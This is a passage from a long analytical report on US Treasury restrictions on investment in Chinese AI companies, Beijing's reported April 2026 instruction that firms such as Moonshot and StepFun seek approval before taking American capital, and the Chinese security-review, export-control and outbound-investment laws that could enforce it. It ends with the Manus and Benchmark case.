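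These tests are harder to evade than a 50 per cent rule, which a company can avoid by selling a few more shares to foreigners. They are also harder to apply, because an investor can read ownership percentages in a shareholder register but has to study a company's contracts and ask how its managers make decisions to find out who really directs it. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, said in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News that the new rule would "require more substantial compliance programs to manage risk".

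### Blacklists and Americans abroad

The draft adds two more to the government lists that already turn a notifiable deal into a prohibited one. They are the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it considers Chinese military companies and a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies of concern. Rhodium Group points out that a notifiable deal would be prohibited if any affiliate or subsidiary of the target were listed, even if the target itself were not.

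This would make little difference to a company that only develops AI, because the draft bans investment in it anyway. It matters for sectors that keep a reporting tier, particularly semiconductors. Suppose an American fund wants to back a private Chinese maker of ordinary chips. The fund could invest and file a report, unless the chipmaker's sister company is on the 1260H list. The fund would therefore have to check the whole corporate group before each round, in case the Pentagon has added a company to the list.

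According to Rhodium Group, the draft would also require American executives at foreign companies to personally notify the Treasury of any notifiable deal they "knowingly" direct, which they do not have to do now.

An American on the investment committee of a Gulf sovereign wealth fund may now vote to invest in the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model, because the deal would only be notifiable. Under the draft, the American would have to stay out of that decision and every other private investment in a Chinese AI developer. If the fund were investing in the maker of ordinary chips, the American could take part but would have to report the deal to the US government.

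Foreign employers may not want their staff to send details of confidential deals to the US government. The simplest way to avoid this is to keep Americans off the committee. Rhodium Group mentions the concern that such rules make US persons look like liabilities.

### The $50,000 figure and the exceptions

According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the draft would apply only to investments of more than $50,000. The current rule has no minimum for share purchases, so this would loosen the rule for very small deals. The report does not explain whether the minimum would apply to bans as well as reporting duties, or whether an investor would have to add several small purchases together. Until the final text clarifies both points, splitting an investment into pieces of $50,000 would be risky.

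A minimum this small would make little difference to venture capital. MiniMax's seventh round was about 7,800 times as large, and even the $92,478 stake in the Amidi case was well above it. The minimum would mainly help individuals who put small sums into start-ups.

The exception for stock market purchases matters far more. The same report lists them among the investments that the draft would exempt, and Skadden found that the Act largely keeps the existing exceptions. The ban would therefore apply mainly to investment in private companies. Americans should still be able to buy shares in a Chinese AI company once it has listed, even though they could not have joined its earlier funding rounds.

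### The dispute over its breadth

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that a stronger programme will "prevent our adversaries from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies", in a statement that Stan quotes. The Treasury's wider argument, taken from the Act, is that American investment in dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications, can help a rival state modernise its army, watch its population and abuse human rights. The Treasury gives more specific reasons for biotechnology, including biological weapons and the security of American supply chains, which the law firm Wiley quotes in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

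The dual-use argument supports a broad rule better than a narrow one. If an army can adapt a model built for office work, an investor can learn little about the eventual risk from the developer's stated purpose. But the argument does not show that every AI developer poses such a risk, and it is much weaker for the clothing retailer than for a company that trains large general-purpose models.

Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies supports the proposal. In the Associated Press report on ABC News, he said the proposal signals to markets that Washington is tracking where American capital goes and what it helps build. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official now a partner at the law firm King & Spalding, expects the eventual changes to "put more teeth behind the outbound investment program".

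Lawyers and analysts disagree about how much the draft changes. Wiley's alert describes "modest changes to the scope of covered technology and countries of concern", though it counts the AI and biotechnology restrictions among the most significant. WilmerHale calls the AI ban significantly more restrictive than the current regime. The changes are more than modest for AI investors, who would lose the reporting option entirely, though "modest" may fairly describe the effect on the programme's basic structure, which would still combine prohibitions with reporting duties.

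Rhodium Group takes the draft's breadth as confirmation that competition over technology sets hard limits to deal-making with Beijing, even though President Trump's second administration has been keen to make deals and fairly relaxed about technology controls. The timing alone is weak evidence for this, because the Act obliged the Treasury to write new regulations whatever the state of relations with China. The Treasury's own decisions to choose the AI ban and add biotechnology are better evidence, although Wiley's alert traces the biotechnology restrictions to the administration's "America First Investment Policy" of February 2025, which told the Treasury to consider them. The administration could still narrow the rule before it becomes final. Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, have extended their trade truce only into January, so the two governments may well be negotiating while the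 Treasury finishes its work.

A common objection is that investors from other countries could still buy what Americans cannot, a concern the Treasury itself has about biotechnology. *Treasury Coins Act Proposal Brings Biotech into Outbound Investment Restrictions*, from MichBio, a trade association for Michigan's bioscience companies, raises questions about how the rule would affect international partnerships and financing. In AI, a Gulf or European fund could replace a California venture fund. The Chinese company would still get its money, and Americans would lose the profits and a close view of the company's work.

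The strength of this objection depends on what a Chinese company loses when an American investor leaves. An investor from Abu Dhabi can fund computing just as well as one from California. American venture investors may be harder to replace as a source of customers, recruits and advice, intangible benefits that the Treasury has stressed since the programme began. A ban could therefore hold back a young company that needs such help but barely affect an established one that mainly needs cash.

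The objection would also be weaker if other governments adopted similar controls. The Act encourages federal agencies to work with allies on this, and Skadden notes that the European Union began considering its own programme in 2025. Rhodium Group expects Washington to apply pressure through the economic security clauses in its trade agreements. But a programme under consideration does not stop European funds from investing, and Gulf states have their own reasons to keep investing in Chinese AI.

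### When the new rule could take effect

Comments close on 7 December 2026, and the Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. That leaves the Treasury 96 days to consider the comments and publish the rule. Majerus described the proposal as "just the first step in a fairly long process". The final rule may not take effect immediately. The Treasury published the current rule on 15 November 2024, and it took effect 48 days later.

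The proposal is not retroactive, according to Wiley's alert. A fund that lawfully bought shares in a Chinese AI company in 2025 would not have to sell them, but it normally could not join the company's next private round once the ban applied. Until then, US rules still allow American investors to make the notifiable AI investments that the proposal would prohibit.

The U.S. Treasury plans to add dates to both the current regulations and their replacement so that each continues to apply to conduct that occurred while it was in force. An investor who fails to report a notifiable deal in January 2027 could therefore still face a penalty under the current rule after the new one has replaced it.

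## What Beijing told its AI companies in April 2026

Nearly everything the public knows about China's restriction on American capital comes from one article, which Bloomberg Law published on 24 April 2026. The Chinese government has not published any text of the restriction or reasons for it, and its state planning agency denies ever requiring technology companies to refuse foreign investment. In contrast, the US outbound investment rule, the Treasury's reasons for it and the draft that would replace it are all public.

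### The Bloomberg report

Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private firms "in recent weeks" to reject US-origin capital in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. One person said that Moonshot AI had received this guidance from the NDRC. Another said that StepFun, a rival AI developer in Shanghai, had received similar instructions. The Bloomberg Law article does not name the other firms or agencies. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) took part in an NDRC-led investigation into Meta's purchase of Manus, the deal that prompted the restrictions, but the article does not establish that MOFCOM told any company to refuse American money.

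The article first says that regulators "plan to restrict" technology firms, then that some firms had already received instructions. These could both be true if officials had started with a few prominent companies while still working on a broader policy. The article does not make clear whether the restriction applied to companies that had heard nothing by late April.

Bloomberg's sources said that officials mainly wanted to stop Americans from owning parts of companies in fields that matter for national security. Bloomberg also inferred that officials were worried about Chinese technology leaking abroad, because Beijing had recently restricted Hong Kong listings by Chinese companies incorporated overseas. These two aims could lead to different decisions about an American fund that wants to buy 2 per cent of a company, with no board seat and no access to technical information. Officials might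 approve the purchase if they mainly fear leaks, but refuse it if they object to American ownership itself.

Other news organisations repeated the story but added little evidence. Reuters could not immediately verify it. The NDRC, Moonshot and StepFun did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters and had not answered Bloomberg either.

### The correction about ByteDance

ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, also runs one of China's most popular AI chatbots. Reuters first reported that regulators had told ByteDance not to allow secondary sales to US investors without clearance. The Reuters reporters Sultan and Lamba later corrected this to say that regulators had "decided on" restrictions for ByteDance, which is also how Bloomberg had put it. On 19 May, after the correction, Fortune (2026) still listed ByteDance among the companies that the NDRC had instructed.

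The evidence that the restriction binds ByteDance is weaker than the evidence for Moonshot and StepFun, because a decision inside the government may not have reached the company, and officials can still change that decision.

According to one of Bloomberg's sources, regulators also do not want ByteDance to approve secondary sales of its shares to US investors unless the government agrees. Bloomberg pointed out that ByteDance might not need new money from outside investors, in which case restricting funding rounds would have little effect. Its existing shares can still change hands, though, and private companies commonly keep a right to consent to such transfers. The government would control American purchases through that right. The planned restriction might not cover every purchase, because an American who buys into a fund that already holds ByteDance shares may not need ByteDance's consent.

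Nothing in the report would stop Americans from selling ByteDance shares. ByteDance has since planned to buy back up to $6 billion of shares from existing investors at a valuation of about $400 billion, according to The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation*. An American holder could sell in that buyback without any new American investor buying shares.

### The official denial

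The NDRC responded publicly four weeks later, at a press conference on 22 May. When a journalist asked about the reported plan to have Chinese firms refuse US capital, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao replied, "We have never required Chinese technology companies not to accept foreign investment," according to a Reuters report by Zhang, Baptista and Woo. Li added that foreign investment must comply with Chinese law and not harm national security or China's interests.

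Reuters and the *South China Morning Post* both called this a denial. Deng's *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'*, in the *Post*, also quoted Li as saying that China's door "will only be more open". But Li's words do not contradict the central claim in Bloomberg's article, which was that companies needed approval to take American capital. Li denied only that they were required to refuse foreign capital. A company under the rule Bloomberg described could still take money from Abu Dhabi, and from California if the government agreed. Officials might also not regard private guidance as a "requirement".

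Li's answer is evidence against a blanket order to turn foreign investors away, and it is the only official statement that responds directly to the Bloomberg report. However, neither the press reports nor *China never barred tech firms from accepting foreign investment* (2026), the account in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, includes a statement by Li that Chinese AI companies were free to accept American investment without asking permission.

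The NDRC had reason to sound reassuring, because its order to unwind the Manus deal had alarmed start-ups and foreign businesses. In June, Jing Qin, head of the NDRC's foreign investment department, promised to keep foreign investment policy stable and predictable, according to *国家发展改革委：鼓励支持外资企业长期深耕中国市场* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. At a meeting in September, the NDRC told representatives of more than 60 American companies operating in China that they were welcome to expand, according to Xinhua's *U.S. companies welcome to expand in China* (2026). Both assurances concerned foreign companies that do business in China and left open whether an American venture fund may buy shares in Moonshot.

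### The missing terms

Bloomberg's article gives the outline of a rule but few of the details that a company would need in order to follow it.

| | Reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Moonshot, StepFun and several unnamed firms; a decision about ByteDance | Whether it binds companies that no regulator has contacted |
| Deals | Funding rounds; for ByteDance, secondary sales to US investors | Loans, convertible notes and public offerings; secondary sales at other companies |
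| Money | Capital of US origin | How officials define it, and whether small stakes are exempt |
| Approval | The government must approve explicitly | Which agency decides, by what criteria and how quickly; whether a company can appeal |
| Existing American shareholders | Nothing | Whether they may keep their shares, buy more or exchange them |
| Timing | Some firms had instructions by 24 April | Any deadline for complying, and any end date |

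The definition of American capital may matter most, because much of the money reaches China through funds registered elsewhere. Suppose a Singapore fund with Singaporean managers raised $200 million, including $80 million from American university endowments, and offers $50 million to an AI company in Beijing. If officials go by the managers' nationality, the company can accept without asking for approval. If they trace the money to its source, $20 million of the $50 million is American, and the company may need approval for some or all of the investment. The company might not know where the money came from, since funds do not usually publish a list of their limited partners.

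Bloomberg's phrase "capital of US origin" seems to fit the second approach better. But it is a journalist's paraphrase of what unnamed people said, so it would be unwise to read it like the text of a regulation.

When Moonshot planned in May to dismantle its offshore structure, it said that existing foreign investors could remain through a joint venture, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI plans IPO revamp*. This suggests that the government was not forcing every foreign shareholder out. It is still unclear whether an American needs approval to exchange Cayman shares for mainland ones, even though the exchange brings Moonshot no new money.

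The public record also shows little about how officials handle requests. Yicai Global (2026) named only Chinese investors in Moonshot's $2 billion round in May. That could be because officials refused American money, or because no Americans tried to invest, perhaps deterred by the US rules.

### Why "approval requirement" fits

Bloomberg described an approval requirement, not a ban, because the firms may accept American capital if the government approves it. It would be a ban in practice if officials refused every request, but there is no public evidence that they have.

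"Law" is also wrong, because the government has not published a text and no legislature or ministry is known to have adopted one. It isn't clear whether officials gave the instruction in writing. "Approval requirement" fits because the companies reportedly have to ask first. "Requirement" may sound too strong for something the NDRC could call advice, but companies have good reasons to treat such advice from the NDRC as binding.

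### Window guidance

Chinese regulators often tell companies privately what they want instead of issuing a rule. This is usually called window guidance, a term from Japan, where the central bank used to tell commercial banks how much to lend. The economists Dikau and Volz, in *Out of the window?*, describe it as a relatively informal instrument that works by "benevolent compulsion". They studied how China's central bank and banking regulator used it to steer loans towards environmentally sustainable businesses and away from heavy polluters. In a working paper on the same subject, they call it a central policy instrument and note how little is known about it.

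AI start-ups depend on the government, even though the NDRC does not supervise them the way a banking regulator supervises banks. The timetable for Moonshot's planned Hong Kong listing depends on regulatory approvals, according to Sacra's company profile *Moonshot AI*. In April, StepFun was considering a Hong Kong listing and was already unwinding its overseas entities to satisfy regulators. State-backed investors help finance both companies, according to Fortune. A founder who defied the NDRC over one American investor could put the listing and later funding at risk.

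Officials can also pressure individuals. The *Financial Times* reported in March that China had barred two co-founders of Manus from leaving the country. Bloomberg reported no threat against Moonshot or StepFun, but the NDRC may not have needed to make one.

Informal instructions let regulators act within days, target three companies instead of three thousand, and quietly reverse course if relations with Washington improve. Regulators can also continue to say in public that China welcomes foreign capital. According to The Diplomat (2022), Chinese officials often let a new activity grow with few explicit rules, then give informal guidance when they see misbehaviour, and write explicit rules if the guidance does not work. By that account, the April instruction could be an early version of a later published rule.

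### What it costs companies

Regulators have acknowledged that window guidance makes markets less predictable. In 2018 the Shanghai Stock Exchange promised to stop using it to influence trading, to give the market "a clear view of what to expect from regulators", according to Caixin Global's *China to End Verbal Guidance to Regulate Stock Market* (2018). That promise applied to share trading and did not bind the NDRC.

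Private instructions also leave companies with unequal information. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *Global banks ‘hassled’ by China’s mystery data rules* that Chinese regulators had given individual firms unpublished guidelines on sending data abroad, so some foreign banks did not know about rules that their competitors had seen.

An AI company that has received no instruction faces a similar problem. A hypothetical start-up in Hangzhou, for example, needs $30 million. A California fund offers the money for 10 per cent of the company, valuing it at $270 million before the investment. A Chinese fund offers the same sum for 12.5 per cent, a pre-investment value of $210 million. The start-up could ask the NDRC whether it may take the American offer, but it does not know how long an answer would take, and asking might draw attention to it. It could accept the American money and hope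 that the requirement does not apply. Or it could avoid the risk by taking the Chinese offer and giving up another 2.5 per cent of the company. If many founders choose the Chinese offer, the instruction will affect far more companies than those that received it.

The American fund also has trouble drafting its contract. Investors often make a deal conditional on a regulator approving it by a certain date, but that condition is hard to write when nobody knows which agency decides or whether approval is required at all.

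A company has little prospect of challenging an instruction in court. Chinese courts generally cannot review an agency's regulatory documents directly, according to The Regulatory Review's *China's Central Government Seeks to Rein in Regulatory Documents* (2019). A company can ask a court to examine such a document only while also challenging an official action based on it. A start-up that followed private advice and turned an investor away might have no official action to challenge and no document to show the court.

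### Formal rules since April

China has since adopted new investment rules and proposed new export controls, but neither turns the April instruction into a published approval procedure.

The investment rules took effect on 1 December 2026. They allow the authorities to prohibit or limit investment in China by foreign companies and individuals, according to Kommersant's *Китай ужесточил надзор за зарубежными инвестициями* (2026). The power is aimed at foreigners who damage the rights of Chinese investors. Kommersant found the NDRC's explanation of such damage somewhat vague, but it refers to cases in which foreigners demanded technology from the Chinese side. The rules would not obviously affect an American fund that only wants to join a Chinese company's funding round.

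The draft export controls, published in October, cover 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. They concern technology leaving China rather than money entering it, but Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), said their registration requirements could affect cross-border investments and corporate deals. A Chinese company might therefore have to register if an American investor wanted detailed technical information about a model before buying shares. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the government has not yet announced a final version.

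## The Chinese laws that can enforce the requirement

No penalty for ignoring the April instruction is publicly known. If Moonshot sold shares to a California fund without asking, officials who wanted to undo the sale would need either a law that allowed it or informal pressure. They might be able to use four sets of published rules: the foreign investment security review, the limits on foreign ownership and offshore listings, the controls on technology exports, and the new regulations on Chinese investment abroad. These rules cover takeovers well but mostly don't cover the small share purchases that the instruction reportedly concerns.

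### The foreign investment security review

The foreign investment security review is the closest thing Chinese law has to a general power to approve foreign investors. The NDRC and MOFCOM lead it jointly under their *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020), which have been in force since 18 January 2021. The review's office is in the NDRC, which used the review in April 2026 to prohibit Meta's purchase of Manus.

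The measures apply to investments that foreigners make "directly or indirectly" in China, including new businesses and purchases of shares or assets. The foreign investor or the Chinese party must file before investing in either of two situations:

- The business is in the arms industry or supplies it, or the site is near a military facility. The size of the stake does not matter, as IBA's *China issues new foreign investment security review measures* points out.
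- The business is in another important sector with a bearing on national security, and the investor gains "actual control" of it. The sectors include important information technology, internet services and "key technologies".

The measures do not define national security or name particular technologies, so officials have wide discretion to decide that an AI company qualifies. Whether an investor has control is harder to decide. An investor has control if it holds at least 50 per cent of the shares. An investor with less also has control if its votes give it "major influence" over the decisions of the board or the shareholders, or if it can otherwise exert major influence over the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology.

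In the invented example, a California fund offered a start-up in Hangzhou $30 million for 10 per cent of its shares. If the fund gets ordinary shares and an annual report, it has no actual control, and nobody has to file unless the start-up does defence work. But venture investors usually want more. If the fund can also appoint one of five directors and veto the annual budget, the director cannot decide a vote alone, but the veto is arguably major influence over the company's finances. The measures give no examples, so a cautious lawyer might file.

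Officials could also try to review a passive stake. Article 2 subjects any foreign investment that could affect national security to review, without mentioning control, and Article 15 lets any agency, company or member of the public propose a review. But Article 4 lets the office demand a filing only for investments in the two situations above. A small passive stake in a civilian AI company therefore probably falls outside the system, though officials could argue otherwise from the wording of Article 2. American law is clearer on this point. Zhou (2026) notes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that a 2018 statute lets CFIUS review some investments in critical technology that don't give the investor control.

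A filed investment can go through three stages, and the parties may not complete it while they wait.

| Stage | Time limit | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Initial screening | 15 working days | No review needed, or begin a review |
| Ordinary review | 30 working days | Pass, or begin a special review |
| Special review | 60 working days, which the office may extend | Pass, pass with conditions, or prohibit |

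The three limits add up to 105 working days, or 21 weeks if there are no holidays. Time spent answering requests for more documents does not count toward the limits, and a change to the investment plan restarts the count. A start-up that spends $5 million a month would use about $24 million in 21 weeks, most of what the California fund was offering. Most deals would presumably finish sooner, and the parties can consult the office informally before filing.

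If the office prohibits an investment that has already been made, the investor must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the investment. If parties didn't make a required filing, the office first tells them to file, and they face a forced sale if they refuse. The measures contain no fines, but they put offenders on the state's credit records and expose them to penalties from other agencies. They set no time limit for the office to act on an unfiled investment, so years later it could still contact an investor who misjudged whether the deal gave it control.

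Many foreigners hold their shares through a Cayman Islands company, but the word "indirectly" suggests that this still counts as investing "in China". A commentary in the National Law Review lists offshore transactions and contractual control as forms of investment, and Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, writes that regulators generally look at the substance of a deal rather than where the holding company is registered. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* expresses more doubt that the measures reach a company that has really left China, or that officials could enforce an order against parties outside the country. Those doubts matter much less for a company like StepFun, whose business is on the mainland.

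Article 22 leaves the securities regulator to write separate rules for foreigners who buy shares in mainland companies on a stock exchange.

### Ownership limits and offshore parents

China also limits foreign ownership by industry through a "negative list." Under the implementing regulations of the Foreign Investment Law, the NDRC and MOFCOM propose the list with other departments, and the State Council, China's cabinet, must approve it.

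The list is poorly suited to enforcing the April instruction because it treats American and Emirati funds alike and caps foreign ownership instead of providing for the review of individual deals. For example, the usual limit for a business with an internet licence lets foreigners buy up to half of it without special permission under the list. Many companies also use a VIE to avoid the cap.

Regulators have more influence when such a company wants to list. Since March 2023, an offshore parent whose business is mainly in China has had to complete a filing with the China Securities Regulatory Commission before it lists abroad or in Hong Kong, and the authorities can stop a listing they think endangers national security. No published law bans Cayman parents outright, and the pressure in 2026 on companies such as StepFun and Moonshot to move their parents onshore seems to have come largely through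 the listing process.

Moving the parent to the mainland makes several of the other rules easier to apply. A Cayman company can record a fund's purchase of new shares in the Cayman Islands, but a mainland company has to report its foreign investment to the Chinese authorities, and the investment is clearly in China. The ownership ceilings also apply directly. For example, foreigners might own 60 per cent of a Cayman parent that controls a licensed business by contract. If the licensed business becomes the new parent and the ceiling is 50 per cent, they cannot all swap their shares for equal stakes in it. Some would have to sell, or the company would have to put the licence in a separate business with enough Chinese owners.

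None of this turns a 2 per cent American stake into an illegal one. It does give officials a chance to see the stake.

### When a share sale counts as an export

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2025), reports that China has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, including on 15 July 2025. The current version restricts some AI technologies, such as personalised recommendation systems. The draft of 16 October 2026 would go much further. It would add 40 technologies, banning exports of 14 and requiring licences for 26.

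A large model's technology could fall under the draft in any of three ways, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026):

- its training took 10²⁶ floating-point operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain assessments.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). The draft does not name any models.

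The two size tests can give different answers for a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Take an invented model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them at a time and learned from 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is 9 per cent of the computation threshold, but the model still meets the parameter test. The hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model from Beijing meets neither. It could still qualify through the rankings, but the draft does not specify which rankings count. A developer's technology might therefore become restricted because a rival's model dropped out of the top ten.

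The draft would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ban would also cover AI that writes and alters malicious code.

The controls on restricted models apply when the technology itself moves from China to another country, MOFCOM's spokesperson explained in October. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers in Germany would be an export, but letting the customer use it through an app or a programming interface would not, because the customer receives only the model's answers. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, though a company that has published a model's parameters could still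 hold unpublished training methods that the controls cover.

Under that test, an ordinary share sale is not an export, because the technology stays in Hangzhou. But a temporary registration rule treats some changes of ownership as exports. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement with the Ministry of Science and Technology, has required companies since 16 October to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies. Companies must register when they transfer ownership of the technology abroad, when they license it for use abroad, or when its owner or actual controller becomes a foreign entity. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice.

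If an American company bought all of a Chinese developer with a listed technology, the developer would have to register the deal as an export even if no engineer or file left China. The rule also applies to exports that had begun by 16 October but were not complete. It would not normally apply to a fund that bought 10 per cent, because the owner and the controller would stay the same. It is less clear whether the rule applies when an offshore parent, such as a Cayman company, already controls the developer. The controller is then arguably foreign before the American buyer arrives, and the announcement does not explain whether a change in the parent's shareholders counts.

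A small investor could still cause an export by asking for the model's parameters and training code before it buys a stake. The start-up could avoid this by letting the investor's engineers test the model through an ordinary account.

Registration requires the company to report who will receive the technology, where it is going, what it is for and what it is expected to earn, but not to obtain approval. The restricted technologies on the list would need licences, some of them automatic, only once the revised catalogue is in force. EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) cites a Reuters source as saying officials could finish the catalogue before 2027, but the official notice gives no date.

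Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that the approach reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad. That aim differs from excluding American shareholders. MOFCOM's spokesperson described the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

### Rules on Chinese investment abroad

The State Council's outbound investment regulations govern money and technology that leave China, but they also affect foreigners who buy into Chinese companies with offshore parents. They took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Article 34 and the official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026). China Money Network gave the date as 1 June, which is when the government published the regulations. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) describes them as the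 first State Council-level regulation dedicated to outbound investment. Until then, companies mostly followed rules from individual ministries.

The regulations are connected to offshore parents through their definition of an investment, which covers any case where a Chinese company or resident contributes assets, equity or financing and directly or indirectly gains ownership, control or related rights in a business abroad. A founder in Beijing who owns 30 per cent of a Cayman company would seem to have made such an investment. The law firm Han Kun (2026) lists the inclusion of individuals among the regulations' main changes, although the NDRC and MOFCOM still have to write the detailed rules for individuals.

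Article 15 provides for security reviews of investments abroad and of "the transfer or disposal of related assets, rights and interests". If the founder sold some of the Cayman shares to an American fund, officials could argue that the sale was a disposal and review it. The law firm Morrison Foerster concludes that entirely offshore deals and reorganisations may need review if they could affect China's national security, wherever the companies are registered. It expects trouble for what it calls "offshore washing", in which Chinese technology companies use foreign structures to raise capital, move staff and assets, and prepare for a sale.

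This power could cover smaller deals than the 2021 measures do, because Article 15 does not mention control. Article 15 is also far less detailed than the measures. It sets no minimum stake, review stages or time limits, and it does not tell an investor when to file. If the seller is an American fund that bought its Cayman shares years ago, it is hard to see what Chinese investment abroad there is to review.

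Under Article 13, investors may not transfer a banned technology abroad, or a restricted one without permission, by sending technical staff, organising people to work abroad, giving technical guidance across borders or arranging training. Suppose a company in Hangzhou opens a subsidiary in Singapore and moves 20 engineers there who know how to train its largest model. The engineers can rebuild much of the system from what they know, even if the company sends no files. If the technology is restricted, the company needs permission to transfer it this way.

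Article 13 adds little for a company whose technology is not already in the export catalogue, and the catalogue will not restrict the large-model technologies in the October draft until that draft becomes final. The article is also addressed to investors. An engineer who resigns and takes a job in California has not obviously made an outbound investment, although other laws on trade secrets or exports might apply.

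A company that makes a prohibited investment must stop, sell what it bought and give up its illegal gains. If it refuses, it faces a small fine of 0.5 to 1 per cent of the amount invested, or $500,000 to $1 million on a $100 million investment. The English translation in Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* gives the range as 5 to 10 per cent, but the Chinese text beside it uses the sign for parts per thousand. A company that defies a security review decision faces a fine of unstated size and, if it has endangered national security, a possible ban of one to three years on investing abroad. The ban is likely to hurt a company with foreign offices more than the fines would.

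The regulations could also affect the American side of a deal. Article 25 allows penalties, including a ban on investing in China, against foreigners who break off normal transactions with Chinese companies "in violation of normal market transaction principles". An American fund that signed a deal and then withdrew because of the Treasury's rules might be at risk of these penalties. Officials have said that the powers are defensive and do not affect normal business, but it is unclear from the text whether obeying an American investment ban counts as normal business.

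### What each law would catch

The table shows how the four sets of rules apply to a civilian AI company that has a technology on the October list and still has a Cayman parent.

| Deal | Security review | Ownership limits | Technology export controls | Outbound investment regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American fund buys 10 per cent in a funding round, with no special rights | Probably not | Not below the ceiling | Only if technology is handed over | Possibly, as an offshore deal |
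| An American fund buys 2 per cent from an existing shareholder | Probably not | Not below the ceiling | No | Possibly, if the seller is Chinese |
| The company moves its technology and engineers to Singapore | Not without a foreign investor | No | Yes, registration now and perhaps a licence later | Yes, if it invests abroad to do so |
| An American company buys the whole business | Yes, if officials see a bearing on national security | Yes, in restricted industries | Probably, as a change of control | Possibly, for Chinese sellers of offshore shares |

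The April instruction goes further than the four published laws on funding rounds in which the investor gains no influence and sees no technology. None of the laws clearly requires approval for such a round. They also don't single out American capital, so a start-up that replaced a Californian investor with one from Abu Dhabi would face the same published rules.

The planned restriction on ByteDance would go further still. If one American fund sold ByteDance shares to another, total foreign ownership would not rise, and the company would receive no new money and transfer no technology. Officials could hardly call the sale a takeover or a Chinese investment abroad, so they would have to rely on ByteDance to refuse consent.

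Officials could try to force a small investor out by arguing that the stake might affect national security under Article 2 of the 2021 measures. The investor could reasonably reply that, outside defence, the filing rules cover only investments that give the investor actual control. But the NDRC's own office would hear the dispute, and a company that needed approval for a Hong Kong listing would probably ask the investor to leave before the dispute got that far.

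## Manus, a company questioned by both governments

Chinese law is strongest against takeovers, and in April 2026 the NDRC used it to undo Meta's acquisition of Manus, completed four months earlier. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little help from its user. A year before the NDRC acted, the US Treasury had asked whether the outbound investment rule covered an American venture firm's stake in Manus. Both inquiries depended partly on whether Manus was a Chinese company.

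### Companies in Beijing, Singapore and the Cayman Islands

Manus is a product of a company called Butterfly Effect. An analysis published by Chambers, a guide to law firms, traces the company's history. The founder, Xiao Hong, had started an earlier software company in Wuhan in about 2015. He and his colleagues set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022, and its engineers developed the early version of Manus, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in the analysis. Xiao still held 28 per cent of the Beijing company in early 2025.

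Google's app store lists Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., a Singapore company dating from about 2023, as the developer of Manus. The parent was a Cayman Islands company, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). Manus released the agent to invited users on about 6 March 2025, so at least the Singapore company existed before the release.

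### Benchmark's investment and the Treasury's inquiry

Within two months Benchmark, a Silicon Valley firm and early backer of eBay, Twitter and Uber, led a $75 million funding round in Manus, and a Benchmark partner joined the board. The press reported a valuation of about $500 million, which Manus did not confirm. If that included the new money, the investors bought 15 per cent of the company.

Other American investors criticised the deal in public. Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund posted that Benchmark's partners were not Chinese assets but "assets to China". The Treasury then asked Benchmark whether the rule covered the investment and, if not, why not, Semafor reported on 9 May 2025. Andy Barr, a Republican congressman who had introduced a bill to tighten the rule, also cited the funding round and said Manus was developing "militarized artificial intelligence", according to Export Compliance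 Daily (2025). The rule would have prohibited the deal if that were true, but the product on sale was a general-purpose assistant.

Several large US law firms had told Benchmark that the rule did not apply, for two reasons. They considered Manus a "wrapper", a product built on other companies' models (Anthropic's, Alibaba's and possibly others). They also concluded that the company was not based in China.

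The wrapper argument is plausible but incomplete. The rule treats an application that runs on an AI model as an AI system, so Manus did not escape the definition by using other companies' models. It had a better case on purpose and computation, because it had not designed the agent for armies or mass surveillance and did not train the underlying models. But it did fine-tune some of them, and the exemption for fine-tuning covers only a company's internal, non-commercial use. Suppose it had substantially modified an outside model with 30 billion parameters that had learned from 10 trillion tokens:

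6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations

If the original training counts towards the modified system, the total is 18 times the notification threshold, and Benchmark would have had to report the deal. If the changes were too small to count as development, that model would not have triggered the duty to report.

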